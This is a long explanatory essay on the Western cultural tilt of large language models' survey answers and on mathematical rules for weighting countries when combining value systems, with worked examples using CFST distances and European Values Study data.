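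Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the cultural map instead. They put its ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and plotted the answers alongside those of the countries. All five models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the three newest models were asked to answer as someone from a particular country, their answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories.

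A model's agreement with other countries can fall with their cultural distance from the United States even if the model does not answer like Americans. A model that gave exactly the average American answers would show this pattern almost by definition, because agreement and distance would both measure difference from Americans. But a model that answered like Canadians would produce nearly the same pattern, since distances from the two countries correlate at 0.94. The pattern also does not require close agreement with any country. A model whose answers correlated at 0.5 with Americans', 0.4 with Japanese people's and 0.3 with Egyptians' would show a steady decline without being much like any of them.

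Later studies have mostly found the same Western tilt. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared the aspects of a country's culture that models mention when writing about it with those its people consider important. For GPT and Claude, agreement was lower for countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by the cultural fixation index (CFST), but Gemini showed no significant trend. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that even Chinese-made models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents.

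A model's country of origin matters more in other tests. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and rated how positive each description was. Ideological positions differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. A Chinese model can apparently resemble Americans on a values questionnaire and still describe politicians differently from an American model.

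In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, comparing each model's internal state when a prompt named a country with its state when the prompt didn't. Naming the United States changed the state least, which suggests that the models assume an American setting by default. They also measured how far apart the models' internal representations of 43 countries were. These distances correlated at only 0.28 to 0.52 with distances from the World Values Survey.

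The measured distance between a model and a country depends partly on what the researcher asks the model to do. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 101 survey questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 from those of the people in each country. Telling the model where the user came from closed 2 percent of that gap, asking it to answer as someone from the country closed 9 percent, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer closed 21 percent. For Claude, the three prompts worked about equally well.

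### How steady the answers are

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a model's position on the cultural map stays stable when the prompt changes slightly. They put the ten questions to twelve models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Phi3-Mini, Gemma2-2B, Yi-6B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and AceGPT-7B, which was trained on Arabic text. Nine of these have at most eight billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

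For each model and question, they measured how much the answers varied when they repeated the same prompt ten times (σ<sub>seed</sub>). They also measured the variation across 30 versions of the instructions (σ<sub>prompt</sub>), ten in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They then divided the sum by the spread of average answers between models (σ<sub>culture</sub>):

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{seed}+\sigma_{prompt}}{\sigma_{culture}}$$

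The noise-to-signal ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 model–question pairs. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38.

"Signal" here means differences between models, not between countries. A noise-to-signal ratio above 1 means that a single round of questioning can't reliably distinguish a model from the average model, but the model might still be clearly closer to Sweden than to Pakistan. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent. If each is 0.6 times the signal, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, but combining them as independent errors gives 0.85. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over many prompts.

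Friendly and combative prompts on average pushed the models in the same direction, towards secular and self-expression values, so averaging across tones doesn't remove the effect. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 map units, slightly more than the distance between Sweden and the United States in the 1999–2001 scores. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

The map can also exaggerate how extreme a model is, because a national average combines conflicting opinions, while a model can give the same answer every time. GPT-4o-mini and three other models always gave homosexuality the maximum rating of 10, which a country could average only if every respondent gave a 10. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on the survival to self-expression axis, compared with 2.22 for Sweden in 1999–2001.

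Other models changed their answers or refused to give one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer to the question on homosexuality in 25 of 29 other versions of the prompt. Llama3.1-8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B never answered the one on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place either model on the map. They asked all the questions in English, which may have affected the models trained mainly on other languages.

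Even when a language model's answers are stable, they can match a country's answers on each question without correlating with each other the way people's answers do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that the usual measures treat the questions as unrelated, and proposes also comparing the correlations between answers.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. Arif and colleagues built 9,261 everyday scenarios from descriptions of customs in 75 countries, such as whether a host opens a gift in front of the guest. When told the country, three models picked the documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time. When the models gave advice in their own words, it matched the documented behaviour 58 to 75 percent of the time. Adding a false statement about the country's customs reduced how often this advice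 matched by 32 to 47 percentage points.

People's survey answers have a similar limitation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and found that participants' scores on general value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations. These priorities could also reverse from one topic to another. A model could therefore match a country's survey answers and still misjudge what people there would want in a family dispute.

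### Differences within Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–2024. The models were GPT-5.2 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two reasoning settings. Each respondent got a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their answers matched a model's.

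On average, the models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09. They also agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group in the study, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians scored about 0.05 lower than Protestants. Adjusting every country to the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics barely changed the differences between countries.

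Country explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model, which was roughly as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics together. For most of the models, however, it explained much less on the 21 items about general values. Giving Bulgaria more weight would address part of the gap but would not help Muslims in Sweden.

A model can also reach high agreement simply by choosing the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. The two models with the highest average scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to do this.

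### How models represent cultural change

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the cultural map's questions. When the country was named, the estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest surveyed position, on a version of the map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. The estimates were best for Iran and worst for Thailand, so a model's knowledge of a country need not decline with cultural distance from the United States.

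The estimates were out of date, however. They best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the change. Six countries, including India and Japan, had reversed direction at some point, and the models reproduced a reversal in only four of 24 possible cases.

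Adding the year to the prompt didn't bring the estimates closer to the latest survey. A developer who used a model to fill gaps in survey data would therefore get out-of-date distances, and might miss a country's shift back towards tradition.

### Less weight for strong disagreement

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models trained for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The training data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated models' answers. The distance used is disagreement with a general reward model, one trained on broad preference data, rather than distance between countries.

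Their method has two steps. It first discards the pairs of answers on which the general model agrees with the country's rater. It then gives each remaining pair less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees. If *q* is the probability the general model gives to the rejected answer being better, the weight is

$$w = \min\left(\frac{1-q}{q},\,1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *β* controls how steeply the weight falls. With *β* = 1, the weight is 0.67 at *q* = 0.6, 0.11 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.01 at *q* = 0.99.

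The researchers argue that a rating that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and that extreme preferences could bias the model. They also tested the opposite rule, which gives more weight to stronger disagreement. The table shows how often reward models based on OpenAssistant, the smaller of two starting models, predicted the raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries.

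| Training | All test pairs | Pairs where the country's rater and the general model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Less weight for strong disagreement | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| More weight for strong disagreement | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Both steps of the method | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Giving extra weight to disagreement lowered overall accuracy, but it made the models much better at predicting the preferences that set a country's raters apart. Oh and colleagues don't treat a high score in the last column as a success in itself, because it can reflect a skew towards extreme views. Someone who wants to protect distinct cultures might still consider the gain worth the lower overall accuracy. The full method beat equal weights on both tests here, but with the larger starting model, Tülu 3, its overall accuracy was 61.4 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for equal weights.

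The rule can't distinguish a rater's mistake from a sincere disagreement. If the general model assigned a 99 percent probability to the view that a young woman may marry against her parents' wishes, a Pakistani rater's disagreement would count for a hundredth of a normal rating, even if nearly everyone in Pakistan agreed with it. Agreement among a country's own raters would be a better test, but in PRISM people rate answers in their own conversations, so several people seldom rate the same pair. The pairs that kept most of their weight often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. The method may therefore preserve how a country's people like to be spoken to better than it preserves their moral views.

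### Negotiation between regional agents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, tried to produce a consensus by bargaining. They chose one country from each of eight clusters on the cultural map: Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. They fine-tuned a model, or agent, for each country, using a total of about 150,000 question-and-answer texts generated in proportion to each country's survey answers.

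Pairs of agents negotiated over 457 contentious topics. Each agent started with a few guidelines expressing its culture's position. In each round, the program found a Nash equilibrium, a set of weights on the guidelines from which neither agent could gain by changing only its own weights. Each agent then proposed a new guideline, which was scored on similarity to the agent's original position, similarity to the other agent's current position, and novelty, weighted 5:5:2. The negotiation ended when no new proposal improved either agent's score.

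In one case, the American and Iraqi agents settled on respect for sovereignty as the main shared principle, with human rights secondary. Across the seven country pairs, the agents kept 56 percent of their original positions on ten basic values, compared with 50 percent under two simpler methods. A measure of how acceptable each side would find the result averaged 84 percent, compared with about 40 percent under the simpler methods. That measure is hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the gap after negotiation by the gap before it, so a high score would mean the gap hardly shrank.

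Zhang and colleagues call an outcome fair if it is equally far from both starting positions. By this standard, ordinary debate between the agents drifted towards the American position, while the new method stayed near the middle. But the standard rewards extreme opening positions. If one side starts at 8 on some scale and the other at 4, the midpoint is 6, but if the second side starts at 2 instead, the midpoint drops to 5. The standard also gives Denmark the same weight as China and applies only to two parties. Zhang and colleagues did not ask any real Iraqis or Americans whether the result was acceptable.

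After the researchers fine-tuned a pair of agents on the negotiated answers, the agents were closer together on the cultural map, but both had moved towards the traditional end. A compromise on that axis would have moved the more traditional agent the other way.

### Fitting each culture and keeping cultures distinct

Training a model on survey answers can improve its match with each country while making its portrayals of different countries nearly identical. Suppose 70 percent of people in country A and 55 percent in country B answer yes to a yes/no question. A model that reproduces these shares matches a random person's answer 58 percent of the time in A and about 51 percent in B. A model that always answers yes matches 70 percent of the time in A and 55 percent in B, but it shows no differences between the countries or within them.

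Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this kind of collapse in six models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with four to nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as particular people, such as a Chinese female teacher. Fine-tuning improved the match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it reduced diversity, the average difference between answers given for people from different countries. Diversity was between 17 and 32 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards in every model, compared with 37.9 among real respondents.

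The models didn't always converge on people's most common answer. About 54 percent of people said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Leaving American and Australian data out of the training didn't prevent the collapse in diversity. In Gemma-2, diversity fell to 0.5 without those data and to 5.7 with them.

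*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity in groups of five agents that represented Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand without fine-tuning. Of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most diverse group, which scored 36.1, compared with 44.1 for the majority answers of people in those countries. In a separate check, random variation between runs accounted for 7 to 15 points, so the real differences between agents are probably even smaller. Diversity had almost no correlation with how well the agents matched their countries (−0.12), though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 18 models. Letting agents see each other's answers slightly improved the match but reduced diversity.

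The second diversity measure averages only the distances in the shortest network connecting all the agents. With agents at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, the ordinary average distance is 6.7, while the network average is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, because the network leaves out the link from 0 to 10, which are already connected through 1. This resembles a redundancy discount, but it affects only the group's diversity score and doesn't determine how much any culture counts in a decision.

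### Extra weight for populations far from the model

If a model's answers are close to Americans' and far from Egyptians', its developer could try to correct this by measuring each population's distance from the model, giving the furthest ones more weight in training, retraining and measuring again. Increasing the weight with distance would move the model towards outliers, much as raising *p* moves the consensus towards them in the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues.

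Giving more weight to populations further from the model has a different aim from correcting for missing data. Suppose populations A and B have 50 million people each, and the developer wants every person to count equally. A supplies 9,000 ratings and B only 1,000. In A, 80 percent prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, and in B 30 percent do, so 75 percent of the raw ratings favour caution. Counting each rating from B nine times corrects the imbalance and lowers that figure to 55 percent. If the developer then doubles B's weight because B is further from the model, the figure falls to 47 percent, and the weighted majority prefers the blunt answer.

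The first adjustment is complete when A and B count equally, as the developer had already decided they should. The second changes that decision, and the data can't show how much extra weight, if any, B deserves. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* distinguishes the two adjustments. It uses weights that correct for who responded within each country, but avoids weighting countries by population because large countries would then have driven the results.

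A population's distance from a model is also a poor indicator of which data the model lacks. AceGPT-7B had extra training on Arabic text, yet Nguyen and Ahmad found no sign of a shift towards Arab values. Even when they used the midpoint of the scale for its missing answer on national pride, the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. A model can also be far from a population because its developer trained it to reject something many people there accept, such as wife-beating. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* therefore scores models on closeness to WEIRD countries and on conflict with human rights principles.

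The weights would also be unstable because the models' answers are. For example, if a model lies on the line between countries A and B, 2 map units from A and 4 from B, weights proportional to distance count B twice as much as A. If a friendlier prompt moves the model one unit towards B, both distances become 3 and the weights become equal, even though neither country's values have changed.

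## Calculations that turn distances into weights

Anyone can work out distance weights for a few countries by hand. The easiest way to see whether weights make much difference to a consensus value system is to look at a case where researchers combined real value systems under two sets of weights.

### Europe under equal and population weights

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) combined the value systems of 34 European countries. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and three questions from the European Values Study. A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Its priority for permissiveness is one minus that share.

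The other two questions are whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which the researchers treat as a judgement on adoption, and whether divorce can be justified. They put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Religious people's answers represent the judgement of an act under religiosity, and other people's answers represent its judgement under permissiveness. This is a crude way to describe a country's values, and the researchers say they meant it only to illustrate their method.

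When each country supplies a single number, the formula's consensus depends on the parameter *p*. It is the weighted median at *p* = 1, the weighted mean at *p* = 2, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest country at *p* = ∞, where weights no longer matter. The consensus at *p* = 1 is the median because raising a proposed consensus reduces total disagreement if more than half of the total weight lies above it.

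The table shows the consensus for four settings. The figures for *p* = 2, 3 and ∞ come from the 2024 article by Lera-Leri and colleagues. The adoption columns combine the two judgements by multiplying each value's judgement by that value's priority and adding the results. Trevorrow and Ajmeri use this formula for decisions in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*.

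| *p* | Religiosity, equal country weights | Religiosity, population weights | Adoption, equal country weights | Adoption, population weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

At *p* = 1, switching to population weights puts permissiveness ahead of religiosity and turns the verdict on adoption from negative to positive, because Germany, France and Britain have large populations that mostly don't consider religion important. The judgement based on religious people's answers rises from −0.288 to 0.007, which is neutral, and the other rises from −0.054 to 0.187. At *p* = 2, permissiveness is still barely ahead under population weights, but the verdict on adoption stays slightly negative.

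The figure of 0.504 is only one of the possible medians. With 34 equally weighted countries, the two in the middle are Lithuania (0.48) and Russia (0.51), and any value between them gives the same total disagreement. The solving algorithm happened to stop at 0.504, which puts religiosity first, but the usual convention of taking the halfway point gives 0.495, which puts permissiveness first. The verdict on adoption doesn't depend on which median is chosen, because every possible median is negative for both judgements.

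At *p* = ∞, the priority of 0.580 is the midpoint between the values for Georgia and Czechia. Leaving out Georgia, which has less than 1 percent of the population, would lower it to 0.545, while leaving out Germany would not change it. Some results at this setting are also not unique. For the permissive judgement of divorce, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 article gives 0.159. Both are valid because the rule minimises only the largest disagreement across all the judgements, which is about adoption.

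### Two ways to use distance

Distance weights make a country's weight proportional to its average distance from the others. With *n* countries and *d<sub>ij</sub>* for the distance between countries *i* and *j*, the weight is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d_{ij}$$

Similar ideas exist in conservation, where planners with a limited budget have to choose which species to protect. *Measuring biological diversity* describes Eiswerth and Haney's 1992 suggestion to base the diversity of a group of species on each one's average distance from all the others. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) instead takes each member of a collection in turn and adds its distance from its nearest neighbour to the value of the collection without it, calculated the same way. The highest of these totals is the value of the whole collection. A planner can then calculate how much diversity would be lost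 if one species died out.

A redundancy discount starts from similarity. One way to turn a distance into a similarity between 0 and 1 is the exponential formula in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015). With a scale *σ*, which sets how quickly similarity fades as distance grows, the discount is

$$s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma}, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

The sum includes the country's similarity to itself, which is 1. A country that resembles no other therefore keeps its full weight, and two identical countries that resemble no others each keep half of theirs. Biologists weight protein sequences in much the same way. Databases can contain hundreds of nearly identical sequences from closely related organisms, so biologists often divide each sequence's weight by the number of close copies.

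The mathematics of diversity also offers a more thorough version of the discount. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold define a family of measures that account for how common species are and how similar. One of these measures is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. Four equally abundant species with nothing in common score 4, and four identical ones score 1, so the result works as an effective number of species.

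According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), for any table of similarities there is a set of proportions that maximises every measure in the family at once. These proportions can serve as country weights. They can be found by solving for the weights that make every country equally similar, on average, to the weighted whole. If that would require a negative weight, some countries have to be left out, and *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) gives a procedure for identifying them.

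### Four countries worked out

The United States, China, Sweden and Colombia make a good test because Muthukrishna and colleagues published the cultural fixation index (CFST) distances for all six pairs.

| | United States | China | Sweden | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| China | 0.150 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 | 0 | 0.261 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 | 0.261 | 0 |

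Distance weights take two steps:

1. Average each country's three distances. This gives 0.122 for the United States, 0.173 for China, 0.187 for Sweden and 0.182 for Colombia.
2. Divide each average by their total, 0.664. The weights are 0.18, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.27.

The redundancy discount, with a scale of 0.1, takes three:

1. Convert the distances. The United States has a similarity of 0.22 to China, 0.32 to Sweden and 0.36 to Colombia.
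2. Add each country's similarities, including 1 for itself. The sums are 1.90 for the United States, 1.54 for China, 1.55 for Sweden and 1.60 for Colombia.
3. Divide 1 by each sum and rescale the results to add up to 1. The weights are 0.21, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.26.

The next table compares these with other rules. It uses populations of about 340 million, 1.41 billion, 10.6 million and 53 million.

| Rule | United States | China | Sweden | Colombia |
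|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal country weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Population weights | 19% | 78% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Distance weights | 18% | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| Redundancy discount | 21% | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Maximum-diversity weights | 15% | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| Population times distance from a random person | 41% | 49% | 2% | 9% |

The first three distance-based rules all take weight from the United States, which lies between Sweden and Colombia, and divide it almost evenly among the other countries. This changes a consensus only slightly. If the countries rate an act from 1 to 10 and the developer averages the ratings, switching from equal country weights to distance weights can move the average by at most 0.6 points, a maximum reached only if all Americans answer at one end of the scale and everyone else at the other. Switching to population weights instead can move it by up to 4.7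 points.

Diversity doesn't change much either. With the same scale of 0.1, equal country weights give an effective number of 2.43 countries, and the maximum is 2.48. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* points out that equal proportions don't in general maximise diversity, but here they come within about 2 percent of the maximum. Population weights give only 1.39, because China makes up most of the total population.

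Under distance weights, one Swede counts roughly 140 times as much as one Chinese person. The calculation starts from equal country weights, which already give a ratio of 133. Distance raises that by only about 8 percent, so an objection to the final ratio is mainly an objection to counting countries equally.

The last row of the table instead weights each country by its population times the average distance between one of its people and a person drawn at random from all four countries. Most people in this set are Chinese, so the average distance is only 0.035 for a Chinese person, compared with 0.174 for a Swede. A Swede therefore counts about five times as much as a Chinese person. However, this rule treats all Chinese people as identical. Chinese regions are 0.05 apart on average, and including these distances would roughly double a Chinese person's average distance and halve the ratio.

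A developer could also mix population weights and distance weights. *What to preserve* takes this approach to conservation, describing the value of diversity as one ingredient of a rational policy and allowing planners to add the direct benefits of each species. An equal mixture of the two sets of weights would give Sweden 14 percent and China 52 percent, but the developer would have to choose the proportions of the mixture on other grounds.

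### Distance weights on the European data

Distance weights can have a larger effect when countries are spread unevenly. If distance in the European data is the gap between two countries' priorities for religiosity, Georgia gets 5.1 percent of the weight, while Lithuania and Russia, which are in the middle, get 2.3 percent each.

The weighted median rises to 0.56, the figure for Belarus, from a range of 0.48 to 0.51 under equal country weights. The weighted mean rises from 0.53 to 0.56. Both move towards religiosity because the most religious countries are further from the middle than the most secular ones. Switching to population weights changes the median by about as much, but in the opposite direction.

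In this case the distance comes from the same answers that the developer is averaging, so a country gets more influence simply for having an extreme answer. Raising *p* has a similar effect and needs no weights. Using distances from the whole survey would weaken the link between extreme answers and influence, but it would also give a country that is unusual on other topics extra influence over religion.

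### Splitting a country

Dividing a country shouldn't by itself increase its total weight. The table shows Sweden's total weight after it splits into identical parts, each as far from the other three countries as Sweden was.

| Rule | Sweden undivided | Two parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal country weights | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Distance weights | 28% | 36% | 46% |
| Redundancy discount | 26% | 32% | 49% |
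| Maximum-diversity weights | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Population times distance from a random person | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Weighting countries by their average distance from the others limits how much total weight Sweden gains from being split into parts. The parts are at distance zero from each other, which lowers each part's average distance, and together they never get more than half the total weight, however many there are. Splitting Sweden also raises or lowers each remaining country's average distance, depending on how far that country is from Sweden. Colombia's share falls by a much smaller proportion than China's because Colombia is further from Sweden.

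The redundancy discount does better when Sweden is split into two parts but worse with ten. It would divide Sweden's weight exactly among the parts if Sweden resembled no other country. Because Sweden does resemble the others, the discount already reduces its weight before the split, and that reduction matters less with each extra part. Each part also lowers the weights of the other three countries, because they now resemble one more country. With 100 parts, Sweden's combined weight reaches 83 percent. A rule meant to stop many similar cultures from outvoting a distinct one can therefore fail when there are enough similar ones.

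Maximum-diversity weights pass this test, but they can divide weight unevenly between two nearly identical countries. Suppose country B is 0.100 from A, and country C is 0.101 from A and 0.001 from B. With a scale of 0.1, A gets 50 percent, B 16 percent and C 34 percent. B and C together get a fair half, but C gets more than twice as much as B because of a difference far too small for any survey to measure reliably.

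Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, looks for rules that avoid both problems. "Clones" here are near-copies, and the paper requires three properties:

- Symmetry, so that the rule treats items in equivalent positions alike.
- Continuity, so that a tiny change in position doesn't cause a jump in weight.
- Clone-proofness, so that similar items share weight and adding copies doesn't bias the result.

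Berriaud proposes a general way to construct such rules for Euclidean spaces, such as the cultural map, where distances behave as they do in ordinary space. CFST doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, as all Euclidean distances do, so a developer would have to choose a different distance before using these rules.

Weitzman's approach has the opposite problem from equal country weights. In the four-country example, losing the United States would reduce diversity by 0.102, losing China by 0.182, losing Sweden by 0.261 and losing Colombia by 0.244, so proportional weights would be 13, 23, 33 and 31 percent. But if Sweden split into two identical parts, losing either one would not reduce diversity because the other would remain, so both would get zero weight. That makes sense for a planner who can save only one of two identical populations, but it would exclude all Swedes' values from the weighted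 result.

Real regions differ, so some gain from splitting a country may be justified. If India became two countries 0.11 apart (the average distance between its regions), their combined weight under the redundancy discount would be about 50 percent higher than India's, ignoring any resemblance to other countries. Two American regions 0.01 apart would gain only 5 percent. Treating India as one country arguably gives its diversity too little weight, but the size of the correction depends on how finely the country is divided. *What to preserve* raises the same difficulty for conservation, where the proper unit of analysis isn't always clear.

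### Choosing the similarity scale

The scale of 0.1 in the redundancy discount is arbitrary. A developer might start choosing a scale by deciding how similar to count Canada and the United States, which are 0.026 apart on CFST. The table shows how the American weight in the four-country example changes with that decision.

| Scale | Similarity of Canada and the United States | US weight, redundancy discount | US weight, maximum diversity |
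|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 23% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 23% | 0% |

Changing the scale hardly affects the redundancy discount here. At a very small scale no country resembles another, and at a very large one they all resemble each other about equally, so the weights approach 25 percent in both cases. The American share is lowest when the scale is about 0.1, so the example happens to show the discount at nearly its strongest. The scale does affect the order of the other countries, with China getting slightly more weight than Sweden at 0.1 and slightly less at 0.2.

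Maximum-diversity weights are far more sensitive to this setting. At 0.3, the United States gets no weight because a mixture of the other three countries already resembles it so closely that including it would lower diversity. This rule handles splitting best, but it can exclude a country of 340 million people because of a setting that has no obvious correct value.

A simpler discount avoids the exponential formula. It counts two countries as near-copies if their distance is below some cut-off, then divides each country's weight by the number of its near-copies, including itself. This makes the choice of cut-off even more important:

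| Cut-off | Pairs counted as near-copies | China's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | 25% |
| 0.11 | United States and Colombia | 33% |
| 0.12 | United States and Colombia, United States and Sweden | 43% |

China's weight rises by 18 percentage points between the first row and the last, although nothing about China has changed. Small errors in the survey could have the same effect if they pushed a distance across the cut-off.

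### Choosing another measure of distance

Distance weights depend on how the developer measures distance, although they don't need a scale. The next table repeats the calculation with the square root of CFST and with distance on the cultural map. The map distances use the published 1999–2001 positions of Sweden and the United States and rough positions for China (1.0 and −1.0) and Colombia (−1.5 and 0.5), so the last row is approximate.

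| Measure | United States | China | Sweden | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFST | 18% | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| Square root of CFST | 22% | 26% | 27% | 26% |
| Cultural map | 20% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

Taking the square root halves the penalty for the United States without changing any survey answer or the order of the distances. Colombia loses about 3 points under the map, mainly because the map places it relatively close to the United States. China and Sweden end up about equal.

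Uncertainty in CFST itself has a smaller effect. Muthukrishna and colleagues got a change of 0.026 when they dropped half the questions. If all three of China's distances here were larger by that amount, China's weight would rise from 26 to 28 percent.

But the four countries in the example are an easy case because they are all fairly far apart. Distance weights depend mostly on large distances, while the redundancy discount depends mostly on small ones, and which countries count as close can vary greatly between measures. Poland and India are only 0.11 apart on the map, compared with an average of about 2.7 for the four countries in the example. Under a discount based on the map, each would count as a near-copy of the other and get little more than half its normal weight, even if neither resembled any other country. The developer would also have to choose a new scale, because a distance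 of 0.1 is tiny on the map but on CFST is roughly the distance between the United States and Colombia.

### What published aggregation methods use

No published method for combining value systems appears to use distance weights or a redundancy discount. Lera-Leri and colleagues tried only equal country weights and population weights. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, call theirs the only published algorithm for this task, which is a slight overstatement. Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe another, by Salas-Molina and colleagues, which uses several values of *p* at once and doesn't weight by distance either.

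Trevorrow and Ajmeri include weights in their formula, but for simplicity they treat everyone's preferences equally in their experiments and concentrate on *p* instead. To choose *p*, they estimate how egalitarian people in each country are, using European Social Survey answers about whether differences in living standards should be small. This gives a *p* of 2.5.

To test the result, they counted how many of 23 countries had value systems closest to each of five consensus systems. Ten were closest to the one with *p* = 2.5, and seven to the one with *p* = 2.2, which lies midway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results. The two hardly differ. The priority of following tradition relative to having a good time is 0.36 in the first and 0.35 in the second. The test counts every country equally, so it can't show whether other weights would be better.

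Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend a higher *p* where people disagree strongly and minorities need protection. They also suggest an intermediate value to correct for low turnout among poorer citizens in votes on city budgets. But a higher *p* helps the people furthest from the consensus, who may not be the poorer citizens. Giving poorer citizens' votes more weight would correct for their low turnout directly.

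The closest thing to a redundancy discount is a plan for future work in the 2024 article by Lera-Leri and colleagues. They would find communities of people with similar value systems, calculate a consensus for each community, and then combine those consensuses. If every community counted once, fifty similar groups would have no more influence than one distinct group. But a community of ten people could then count as much as one of ten million, and the result would depend on how people were divided into communities.

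Berriaud's rules have other intended uses, such as weighting the tasks in a benchmark for AI systems or the questions in an online tool that matches voters to parties. They might be more useful for weighting the survey's questions than its countries. CFST counts every question equally, so a developer could first discount similar questions and then calculate the distances between countries. This would reduce the influence of whoever decided how many questions to ask about each topic.

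## Ethical arguments for and against weighting by distance

A developer can calculate distance weights easily enough, but needs a moral reason to use them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any AI system that follows society's values into three decisions:

- Standing: whose values count.
- Measurement: how the designers find out what those values are.
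- Aggregation: how the designers combine them.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the people they consult, because even a vote on who may vote needs a list of voters. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) add in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, so combining people's judgements moves the moral commitments elsewhere without removing them.

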